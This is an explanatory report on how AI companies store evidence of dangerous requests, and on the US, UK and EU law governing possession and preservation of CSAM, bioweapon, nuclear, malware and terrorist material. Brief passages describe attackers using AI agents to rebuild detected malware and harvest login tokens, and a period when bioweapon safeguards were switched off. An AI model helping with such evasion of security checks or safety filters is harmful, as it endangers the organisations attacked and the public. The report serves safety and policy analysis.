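# Keeping evidence of dangerous AI requests without stockpiling hazardous content

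## What counts as evidence of misuse, and why a store of it is a hazard

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), scan what people type and upload for signs that someone wants to build a weapon, break into computers or sexually exploit a child. When a scan finds something, the company has to decide whether to store the evidence, in what form, for how long, and who may look at it. Police want this evidence, and so do the engineers who build the scanning systems, users who think their ban was a mistake, and anyone auditing the company's safeguards. But some of it is illegal to possess, some could help an attacker if it leaked, and some consists of private conversations of people who did nothing wrong.

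### The life of a flagged request

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for help making a disease-causing microbe more dangerous. The text of the request (the prompt), any files the user uploads and the model's response together make up the *original content*. A *derivative* is anything the company computes from that content and keeps in its place, such as a score, label, summary or numerical fingerprint.

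The first derivative is created almost at once. OpenAI runs automated tools over prompts, uploads and the model's replies, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. One tool is the *classifier*, a model that scores content for one kind of harm. If the score is high enough, the system marks the exchange as a possible breach of the usage rules, making it a *flagged conversation*. OpenAI usually warns the user or stops the model from replying, and bans the account only in a very limited set of cases. The original and the derivative can then be stored together. For example, the abuse-monitoring logs that OpenAI keeps for developers who build on its models may contain prompts and responses as well as the classifier outputs derived from them.

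OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the next step, in which trained reviewers read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time, because an automated score can miss intent. They dismiss the case, find a violation, or escalate it. The file tends to grow at this stage because a judgment about context is hard to defend later without that context. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that, for its most capable models, the company records each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Such a log can form part of a *chain of custody*, the record showing who held a piece of evidence and that nobody changed it.

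If the violation is serious, OpenAI closes the account, bans the same person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. This requires keeping account metadata, such as an email address or a device identifier, after the account is closed. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the user may receive a notice with reasons and can appeal. Both the notice and the appeal add to the file.

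Whether the case then goes to an authority depends first on its subject. US law requires companies to report apparent *child sexual abuse material* (CSAM), which is a crime to possess in most countries, to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Companies must also keep what they reported for a set time, which is an example of a *preservation duty*. OpenAI filed 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. For threats of violence, OpenAI uses its own judgment and notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 70 a month, compared with about 21,000 CyberTipline reports a month in the first half of the year. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals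 in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals.

People argue about the discretionary step, when a company decides whether to tell the police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems detected the account of the person whom police later accused of killing eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and that the company banned it in June 2025 without telling the police. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Standard. OpenAI said the usage had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. After the attack in February 2026, it contacted the police with information about the suspect. What a company can hand over then depends on what it kept months earlier, when the case seemed closed. In a Florida case, the police became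 involved after the initial flag. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes an arrest report according to which Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office and a person reviewed them before the police became involved. Anthropic has not confirmed that account.

Original content and the records derived from it may be kept for different lengths of time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a flagged consumer chat for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven, so it may hold the scores for several years after deleting the chat. Business customers can also ask for *zero data retention* (ZDR), a contract under which the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. The file on our microbe question would then hold little beyond the classifier's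 signal and the account details. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible CSAM for manual review and reporting, according to a footnote in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

### What the file contains

A case file can hold the request, an uploaded file, the model's output and the account metadata, and these carry very different risks.

A refused request is often harmless text. It is evidence of the user's intent, but it rarely explains how to carry that intent out, since a user who already knew how would have had less reason to ask. If the model refuses the question about the microbe, the log holds only a sentence or two that could appear in a newspaper, whereas an answer may add the instructions that the safeguards are meant to withhold. The worst safeguard failures therefore produce the most useful evidence and also the text that is most dangerous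 to store.

Refusing a request does not remove the material a user uploaded with it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload CSAM and ask the model to describe it. By the time the model declines, the illegal file is already on the company's servers. Much the same is true of a list of stolen passwords pasted into a coding session. A refusal is therefore only a rough sign that a record is safe to keep, because the prompt can include a pasted document more hazardous than anything the model would have written.

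Account metadata contains no hazardous knowledge. It is personal data, and its risk is to the privacy of the person it identifies.

A single request may not be evidence of anything. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that classifiers detect only by analyzing many requests together. Each message may be innocuous on its own, so a company that stores only individually flagged messages may have discarded most of its evidence.

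### Three kinds of hazard

CSAM is *contraband*, material that is illegal merely to possess. Each copy also harms the child shown, who has to live with knowing that someone still has the picture. Secure storage solves neither problem, because an encrypted archive that nobody opens still contains the images. OpenAI notes that because US law forbids both possessing and creating CSAM, a company cannot use it, or even simulated material, to red-team a model (deliberately attack it to find weaknesses).

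Biology is nearly the reverse case, because an answer about pathogens is in most circumstances lawful to write, own and read, and one more copy in a locked store hurts nobody. Such an answer is an *information hazard*, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The danger is disclosure, whether through a hacker, a careless employee or a public court file, and disclosure is hard to reverse because people who have read a method can't be made to forget it. Storage can also make dangerous answers easier to find. A few of them scattered among millions of ordinary chats are hard to locate, but a company that gathers them in one place and sorts them by classifier score creates an index with the worst material at the top.

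In cyber cases, a stored transcript may contain working malicious code and credentials for real accounts, whose owners may never have dealt with the AI company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator, whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage, using AI agents that rebuilt the operator's malware whenever a security product detected it. It also describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, one of whom extracted over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Some of the danger fades as the account owners change passwords and patch software. Keeping malicious code in a locked folder is also normal for a security team. Antivirus companies have stored live malware for decades because they build detection signatures from samples.

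### Who needs the record

Investigators, whether police, NCMEC analysts or a company's own threat team, have to identify a person and prove an act. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to give NCMEC as much information as possible, pointing to reporting fields for IP addresses and device IDs, and to keep documentation of the incident for later police requests. By contrast, NCMEC told the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that Amazon's CSAM reports included "minimal data, not even the file in question or the hash value", according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets an analyst match it to a known image. For AI-generated material, OpenAI also wants reports to include the prompts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated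 Abuse*.

Investigators often rely on metadata. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI counted 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. But non-content data is also easier to get. In the US, OpenAI (2026) releases it on a subpoena, but releases content only on a warrant or its equivalent, so we can't conclude from these counts that police can mostly do without content. In the same policy, OpenAI warns that the records may no longer exist unless an agency asks for them to be preserved.

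People who build detectors need many correctly labeled examples, including conversations that an earlier classifier got wrong, but they have little use for names. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to train its trust-and-safety models on flagged conversations, and a version archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* allows this even for users who have opted out of training.

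Someone appealing a ban needs the text that triggered it, the reason given, and a person willing to read the two together. In a forum post titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter says that OpenAI closed their account after they pasted in candidates' résumés to screen them, then rejected the appeal with a form reply. Nobody has verified the story, but the original messages could probably settle it, which a classifier's score cannot do alone. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The bans cover many sorts of breach, including use from unsupported regions, so these figures do not give an error rate for any classifier. Still, tens of thousands of people had an interest in their records being kept until someone reviewed them, and quite possibly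 in having them deleted afterwards.

Auditors cannot judge whether safeguards worked from flagged conversations alone, because the failures that matter most may be the ones nobody flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a failure, drawing on Anthropic's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled both the blocking of biological-weapons content and the logging of flags on platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 133 million exchanges took place without these safeguards. The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could later run a newer model over every human turn. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read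 the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The system had recorded no scores, so a policy of keeping only scores would have left nothing to check. Still, keeping the originals was fairly easy to justify here. The transcripts came from feedback work rather than customers' private chats, and no outsider had to see them because the company was auditing itself.

### The dilemma and the answers on offer

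Deleting original content can leave each of these users worse off, and keeping it adds to at least one of the hazards. One answer is to keep the content under guard for a limited time, as Anthropic decided to do in June 2026 for its most capable models, even for customers with ZDR. Another is to keep nothing that the company's staff can read. In August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions and send OpenAI only a limited signal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares the two policies. A company can also keep a fingerprint of the content. This may be a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes completely if one bit of the file changes; a *perceptual hash*, which stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image; or an *embedding*,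 a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image. Detector builders can work with substitutes, chiefly *synthetic data*, which are examples generated to stand in for real ones. Under *split custody*, no single party can both hold and read the content. In one form, escrow, an outside party holds the material or the key to it. *Graded access*, also called tiered access, gives people more or less access according to need and vetting. A company can combine several of these answers, and might use one for images and another for text.

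## Child sexual abuse material: the duty to preserve and the ban on possession

Congress reconciled the ban on possessing CSAM with the duty to preserve it by giving companies a narrow permission, which begins when they file a report. Much of what an AI company might want to do with the files afterwards, such as training a better detector, is only arguably covered by that permission or falls outside it.

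### The ban

Sections 2252 and 2252A of Title 18 of the US Code both make it a crime to knowingly possess sexually explicit images of a minor. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or twenty if the images show a child under 12. Neither statute has a general exception for research, security work or building detectors. The closest is a defense for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or took them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defense suits a person who finds an image by accident, but not a company that files thousands of reports a month. A third statute, section 1466A, covers obscene depictions of minors even when no real child exists, including drawings and computer-generated images.

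The word "knowingly" protects a company that hosts a file without being aware of it. That protection ends when a reviewer opens the file and recognizes what it is. The duty to report starts at the same point, because it also depends on what the company actually knows.

### What a company must report and keep

Section 2258A, reproduced as of April 2026 in PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, requires a provider with actual knowledge of an apparent CSAM offense to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. A "provider" is a service that carries electronic communications or offers the public computer storage or processing, and a cloud chatbot seems to fit the second description. The section does not require providers to monitor their users or scan their files, so a company that does neither has little to report. The fines apply only to a knowing and willful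 failure to report.

Congress raised those fines in May 2024 through the REPORT Act, in full the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024):

| Maximum fine for failing to report | Before May 2024 | Now, under 100 million monthly users | Now, 100 million or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First failure | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Later failures | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

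Section 2258A sets no fine for a company that reports properly and then loses the files.

Under subsection (h), a completed report automatically counts as a request to preserve its contents, so neither NCMEC nor the police have to ask. The REPORT Act lengthened the preservation period from 90 days to one year. Ninety days is short for a criminal investigation. In the *Anderegg* case, discussed below, Meta reported the images in October 2023 and a grand jury indicted the sender in May 2024, months after a 90-day period would have ended.

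How much the company has to keep depends partly on how much it chose to report. The section leaves the contents of a report to the provider's "sole discretion", including whether to attach the image, which is how Amazon could send NCMEC reports with almost nothing in them. Subsection (h)(2) partly compensates by requiring the provider to also preserve any "reasonably accessible" files that may give context about the reported material or person. For an AI company, that plausibly means the prompts around an uploaded image, the model's replies and perhaps the user's other uploads. But under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, the surrounding conversation may be gone before anyone reviews the image.

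The same rules can apply to a refused request, such as a text-only prompt asking a model to produce CSAM. The text isn't contraband, because the possession statutes concern images. If the exchange indicates that an offense may be planned or imminent, the company may report it but does not have to. Once it reports, it must keep the text for one year, as it would an image.

The company must store the material in a secure location and limit employees' access to what they need to comply with the preservation rules. Since May 2025, storage must also be consistent with the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. The framework is a general guide to managing security risk. It describes outcomes to aim for, and each organization chooses its own controls, so two companies could protect their archives quite differently and both claim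 to follow it.

A company that deletes its copy at the end of the hold has almost no way to get it back. Police who receive a report may share information from it with the provider when that helps the provider answer a court order or warrant, but section 2258A does not authorize them to return images. Under section 2258C, NCMEC can send providers hashes and other identifiers, without the images, which may let a company recognize a file it has deleted.

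### The liability shield and its limits

Providers must preserve material that is otherwise illegal to possess, so Section 2258B bars civil claims and criminal charges that arise from their reporting and preservation responsibilities. The protection fails if the provider engaged in intentional misconduct, acted with malice, recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of physical injury, or acted for a purpose unrelated to its functions under the reporting and related statutes. The REPORT Act made clear that these exceptions apply to criminal charges as well as civil claims. The provider must also minimize the number of employees who can see the images, and permanently destroy the images if a law enforcement agency asks.

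Congress used the same act to protect two other groups. One is the vendors that NCMEC hires to help with its work. They must meet stricter conditions than providers do. They have to use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent, undergo an independent security audit every year, and promptly fix whatever the audit finds. A vendor loses its protection if it is merely negligent. An AI company holding the same images for the same year has no statutory duty to commission an audit or encrypt end to end, which is odd, since thieves could want its archive just as much.

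The other group is victims. Someone who appears in CSAM as a minor can now send NCMEC a copy without fear of prosecution, and so can a parent or lawyer acting for them. Congress thought even victims needed this protection, which shows how little allowance the possession ban makes for good intentions.

### Whether a company may train a detector on what it kept

Subsection (h)(5), also added by the REPORT Act, lets a company that filed a report keep the report's contents for more than a year, with no upper time limit. The company may do so only "for the purpose of reducing the proliferation of online child sexual exploitation" or of preventing such exploitation.

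A classifier that catches new CSAM would serve both purposes, and building one is probably the best reason to keep the files that long. On a generous reading, Congress has therefore allowed reporting companies to keep the files as training data.

The clause permits a company to *preserve* the files but doesn't mention using them. Congress added it without changing the older rule that limits employees' access to what the preservation duty requires. Training a model on the files requires some form of access, even if no engineer looks at an image, and preserving them doesn't require that access. A company could argue that the rule must also allow access for the new purposes, because otherwise the extra years of storage would help only police who request the files late. I find that argument reasonable, but a prosecutor would not have to accept it.

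It is also unclear whether the liability shield would help. It covers a provider's reporting and preservation "responsibilities", but longer retention is optional. Because the stated purposes are so broad, a court might count training as related to the provider's functions under section 2258A, or it might decide that those functions end with reporting and storage. A lawyer advising the company would have to weigh the benefit of a better detector against the risk of a criminal charge, with only the wording of the statute as guidance.

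The clause clearly covers only providers that have made a report, so a university laboratory or a startup with no reports of its own can't rely on it. A provider can't give them the images either, because Section 2258A lets it disclose reported images only to law enforcement, to NCMEC, or where legal process requires it. Two AI companies therefore cannot pool their archives to train a shared classifier, and neither can show the images to an outside auditor. If training on the images is lawful at all, it is probably lawful only inside the store where the company already keeps them, with very few people involved.

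### How courts hold the same images

Prosecutors and defendants also need the images, but section 3509(m) requires CSAM in a federal criminal case to remain in the care, custody and control of the government or the court. A judge must refuse a defendant's request for a copy as long as the government makes the material "reasonably available". This means giving the defendant, the defense lawyer and any prospective expert witness ample opportunity to examine it at a government facility. Victims have had a similar right of access since 2018.

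Defense lawyers object that an expert may not be able to test the evidence properly in a police office, on the other side's schedule and perhaps without the usual equipment. In *United States v. Knellinger* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia accepted this objection on the facts of that case and ordered prosecutors to provide a copy of the defendant's hard drive. Other courts have mostly refused such requests. The judge in *Knellinger* did not strike down the statute, so later disputes have been about how good the access must be.

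Congress has given several parties with opposed interests a way to examine contraband without receiving a copy. It has created no comparable process for a user who wants to challenge an AI company's account ban, or for someone auditing the company's classifier.

### AI-generated images and the *Anderegg* ruling

The rules so far assume that the file shows a real child. Image generators have made that hard to tell by looking. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on whether the government can punish someone for keeping AI-generated images at home. According to Judge Lee's opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Meta had reported an Instagram user who appeared to have sent such images to a minor. The report came with messages in which the user explained how he had made them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Police traced the account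 to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. They conceded that the images showed no real child.

The outcome depended on four Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state cannot punish someone just for having obscene material at home. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, because they are a permanent record of abuse and the trade in them encourages more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) built on that reasoning to let states ban possession of such images, even at home. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor, because the ban covered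 material that wasn't obscene and no child had suffered in making it. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which covers depictions of invented children. The part at issue here applies only if the depiction is obscene.

The government argued that the *Osborne* exception should cover the obscene images Anderegg had at home, even though they showed no real people. It gave four reasons, according to the copy of the opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026): offenders can use such images to groom children, the images may make abuse seem normal, banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and prosecutors increasingly can't prove which images are real. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002. The Supreme Court had left room for the government to show a stronger link between virtual images and actual abuse, but the government mostly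 repeated its old arguments. The judges also looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. They threw out the possession charge and left the other three charges in place.

Lee and one colleague were unhappy with the outcome and wrote a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that AI-generated CSAM can now be virtually indistinguishable from photographs. Clay Calvert, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, also wrote in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) that the case shows the Court needs to clarify the law.

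An AI company gains almost nothing from the ruling. The right in *Stanley* belongs to a person at home, and the Seventh Circuit repeated that it does not cover selling obscene material or moving it between states. A company's server is not a home, and the images on it have usually arrived over the internet. The decision also binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The Eighth Circuit has upheld a conviction for obscene anime pictures under a different part of section 1466A. In that case, which appears in Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the judges reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional.

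Prosecutors can also use other statutes, including Section 2252A, which applies to computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor. A defendant can escape most such charges by proving that nobody used an actual child, but that defense is unavailable when someone has altered a picture of an identifiable child, as "undressing" apps do. A reviewer who has only the image often can't tell which case applies. The concurrence cites a warning that offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse by making them look computer-generated. Deleting a file without reporting it merely because it looks synthetic would therefore be reckless, and it is safer to treat photorealistic images as real CSAM.

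Section 1466A, which covers obscene drawings of minors, is not on the list of offenses that trigger the reporting duty in section 2258A. It can therefore be illegal for a company to possess an obscene cartoon of a minor even though the company has no duty to report it. Read literally, the preservation rule doesn't cover the cartoon either, and neither does the shield that depends on that rule. The simplest answer is to delete the cartoon unless there is some sign that a real child is involved.

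### The United Kingdom: a defense to prove

The law in England and Wales instead lets someone who holds the material prove a good reason for doing so. The Protection of Children Act 1978 punishes making or distributing indecent photographs of children, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 punishes possessing them. Courts count downloading or copying a file as "making" a new image, so a moderator who saves a picture to an evidence server may need a defense to both charges.

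A defendant charged with possession need only prove a "legitimate reason". For making, a 2003 amendment requires the defendant to prove that the copy was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which concerned a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason but told courts to be skeptical and to ask whether the person was a genuine researcher who had no alternative to holding the material. A company training a detector could argue that it is preventing crime. That argument seems respectable, but it would be weaker if synthetic data or a hash list would have been enough.

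Moderators need to know before any trial whether their defense is likely to work. In 2004 the Crown Prosecution Service and the police chiefs' association signed a memorandum on how they would treat people who handle CSAM professionally. The factors it lists include how quickly someone reported the material, how securely they stored it, and whether they copied more than they needed. The memorandum is guidance and cannot grant immunity, so a company still depends on the judgment of police and prosecutors. It also recognizes the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity whose analysts assess suspected CSAM and compile hashes of it, as a proper place to send reports. The IWF's analysts open these images every day and rely on the same defense.

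AI-generated images raise fewer constitutional problems in Britain than in the US. Since the 1990s both acts have covered "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made, and a 2009 law also bans possession of many non-photographic images. Britain has no equivalent of the right in *Stanley*.

### The European Union: a maximum where the US has a minimum

In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications by barring messaging and webmail services from scanning private messages unless another law allows it. In 2021, a temporary exception, or derogation, began allowing them to scan voluntarily for CSAM. The European Parliament voted down an extension on 26 March 2026, as the Cyprus News Agency reported. The exception lapsed on 3 April, and for more than three months companies had no EU-level exception.

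The Council, which represents the member states, sent the proposal back. On 9 July members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). But rejection at that stage requires a majority of all 720 members, so the proposal survived, with an amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council adopted the amended version on 23 July. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France called the encryption exclusion too broad but accepted it so that reports could resume. Companies may now scan until 3 April 2028, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026). Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain outside the scheme, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial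 chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

The new regulation is much more specific than US law about what a company can do with its finds. The text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), allows a provider to store suspected CSAM and related data only in order to:

- report it;
- block or suspend the user;
- make a hash of material it has reliably identified as CSAM;
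- let the user appeal or go to court; or
- answer lawful requests from the authorities.

The list doesn't include training a classifier. A company that wanted to train one would have to argue that training falls under one of the five purposes, and none of them looks promising. The omission matters because hash matching detects only files that someone has already found, and EUbusiness reports that notifications of new material have risen more than 200-fold in three years, driven by AI misuse. The list does include the user's appeal, which section 2258A does not mention.

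The provider must delete the data once it is no longer strictly necessary for these purposes, and in any case within 12 months of identifying the suspected abuse. The US one-year preservation period starts later, when the company submits its report. If a messaging company identifies an image on 1 March and reports it to NCMEC on 8 March, the EU limit expires a week before the US duty does. The regulation doesn't affect duties to preserve data under "Union or national law", but that presumably means the law of a member state, so a company subject to both systems can't rely on this provision to resolve the conflict. Reporting on the day of identification nearly eliminates the difference, provided that a full year of storage is strictly necessary.

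A standalone chatbot is probably outside this regulation, because someone typing to a model is not exchanging messages with another person. The EU's general data protection law would apply instead. It does not specify a 12-month period, but it requires a company to have a lawful purpose for keeping personal data and to delete the data when that purpose is met. An AI company that also runs a messaging service would have to work out which rules apply to which conversation.

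The European Commission proposed a permanent regulation in May 2022. Negotiators settled most of it in the first half of 2026 but left some points open, the Cyprus News Agency reported in July. According to Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules*, the Council's version would make voluntary scanning permanent. It would also create an EU Centre to process companies' reports and maintain a database of indicators for recognizing abuse material. If the final law includes the Centre, companies might have less reason to keep collections of their own.

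A separate directive covers possession. The current version, from 2011, lets member states exempt realistic images of nonexistent children that someone makes and keeps purely for private use, which is close to the situation in *Anderegg*. In June 2026 negotiators reached a provisional deal on a replacement. It would make possession of AI-generated CSAM a crime across the EU, according to the IWF, and ECPAT's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* notes that the new definition covers material produced for personal use. The deal also protects some people who handle reports, with what EUbusiness' *agreement on eu rules to combat child sexual abuse* describes as a clear exemption from criminal liability for hotlines that victims call for help.

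## Biological, nuclear, cyber and terrorist material: what may be kept and what must be

In most countries a company may lawfully keep a conversation about growing a pathogen or writing malware. Outside the CSAM statutes, laws on dangerous information mostly punish people who pass it on or who hold it with criminal intent, and keeping a locked archive involves neither. Britain is an important exception, because its law can punish people for holding information useful to terrorists even without criminal intent. Few laws require an AI company to keep such text, so the strongest legal pressure on a company with a misuse log is often to delete it, under European data protection law.

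### Biological instructions

The law on biological weapons mostly controls materials. US federal law makes it a crime to possess a pathogen or toxin for use as a weapon. The British list of controlled pathogens, quoted in *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, covers microorganisms and any nucleic acid derived from them, so it does not cover a genome sequence typed into a chat.

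The US statute that comes closest to banning text is section 842(p) of Title 18, which makes it a crime to teach or distribute instructions for an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction. It applies only if the person intends the instructions to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use them for one. A company that stores a model's answer about a dangerous microbe and shows it to nobody has not distributed it, however complete the answer is.

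### Nuclear Restricted Data

US law treats nuclear weapons information differently. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. An older history on the Federation of American Scientists website says the 1946 act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes to establish a program for restricting the spread of information.

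The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced the information, so officials have long regarded such information as "born classified". On that reading, a chatbot's output could be Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it. The courts have never settled whether the theory holds for private work. In 1979 the government won an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, written by a journalist who had no access to classified documents. After other publications printed similar material, the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

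The main offense is disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", according to the copy of the statute in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2274*, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. A lesser offense covers someone who discloses the data with only reason to believe it will have that effect, and a neighboring section punishes acquiring the data with the same intent. A company that finds a weapon design in its logs has not committed any of these offenses.

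In practice, though, its reviewers can't easily tell whether the text is classified. The government's guides to what is classified are often classified themselves, which also makes it harder to build a nuclear classifier. Sending the passage around the office for opinions would spread it to more people without clearances. The cautious course is to lock the record, stop colleagues from circulating it and ask the Department of Energy what to do.

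### Export-controlled technical data

Export rules also restrict who may read a file more than who may own it. In the US, the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses, including some technology for producing pathogens, and the State Department controls technical data about weapons. Under both sets of rules, showing controlled information to a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the US. Permanent residents are exempt. An AI company that employs reviewers overseas, or engineers on work visas, could therefore need a license before some of them open certain conversations.

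This will rarely happen, since both regimes exempt published information, which is most of what a language model learned from. The harder case is an uploaded document, such as an unpublished manual from a defense contractor. A company can generally keep unclassified controlled data on a server abroad if it encrypts the data end to end to the required standard, gives nobody abroad the means to decrypt it and avoids certain countries. Commerce separately exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from its controls on technology for intrusion software, so defenders can usually share what they need to.

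### Malware and stolen passwords

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a reprint of the treaty signed in Budapest in 2001, treats possession of hacking tools and CSAM differently. Article 9 requires countries to criminalize possessing CSAM on a computer, though they may opt out of this requirement. Article 6 requires them to criminalize possessing a hacking program or a stolen password only if the holder intends to use it for an offense such as illegal access or sabotage.

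Article 6 adds that countries should not read it as creating liability where the purpose isn't criminal, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Authorized testing is only an example, so an AI company doesn't need a client's written permission to keep malware that its own model wrote. It needs a purpose other than crime, such as building a detector.

The treaty also lets countries require a minimum number of items before possession becomes criminal. US law sets such a minimum in one federal offense, which covers holding fifteen or more stolen access credentials with intent to defraud. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate had well over fifteen. Anthropic could hold the same stolen login tokens as evidence without committing that offense, because it has no intent to defraud.

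Staff can still break the law by how they use the material. An analyst who tries a stolen password to see whether it works may be committing illegal access. Sharing samples needs more care than storing them, because Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offense to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Under that rule, staff can safely send samples to an antivirus company but not to an anonymous forum.

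### Britain's offense of possessing useful information

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing terrorism, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder meant to help a terrorist, so the offense could cover a biological protocol or a guide to attacking a power grid that would be lawful to store in the US.

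In 2009 the House of Lords narrowed the offense to information that is by its nature designed to give practical assistance, which excludes a train timetable even though a bomber might consult one. A user's statement that they admire an attack or want to carry one out would usually fall outside the offense too. A refused request is again easier to keep than an answer that got past the safeguards.

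A person with a "reasonable excuse" has a defense. Since 2019 the section has given examples, including journalism, academic research, and neither knowing nor having reason to believe that the record contained such information. The last example protects a company that hosts millions of chats it has never examined, but is hard to rely on once a classifier has flagged a chat and a reviewer has read it.

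Content moderation and detector training are not among the examples, but the list is open-ended. A safety team that reads a flagged chat to ban the user and inform the police surely has a reasonable excuse. The argument gets weaker if the company keeps a searchable library of the most useful answers for years with no clear use for it. The burden of proof favors the company more than it does under the CSAM laws, because once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

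Someone who deletes the chat may still have to report what they learned from it. Under the same act, a person who has information that might materially help to prevent a terrorist attack must tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they have a reasonable excuse. In Australia, it has been an offense since 2024 to possess violent extremist material obtained online.

### Duties to keep terrorist content and data the police ask for

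The EU's terrorist content regulation contains the clearest preservation duty outside CSAM law. Under Article 6, a hosting service that removes terrorist content because of an official order or special measures required by the regulation must keep that content, and related data removed at the same time, for six months. The stated purposes are to let someone challenge the removal and to help prevent, investigate or prosecute terrorist offenses.

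A court or authority can extend the six months only for a challenge that is still under way, so police who need the material longer for an investigation must use some other power. The company must secure the archive and let people open it only for the two stated purposes. Neither those purposes nor the ones in the EU's CSAM rules include training a classifier. Training one could perhaps count as preventing terrorist offenses, but that would be a strained reading of a clause about preserving evidence.

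This regulation applies to services that spread users' content to the public, so it does not cover most chatbot conversations, but it could cover a page where people publish chats or AI-generated images. Even on such a page, Article 6 does not apply when a company removes something purely under its own usage rules. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, says the European Commission's evaluation of the regulation, scheduled for 2026, should cover its effects on privacy and data protection.

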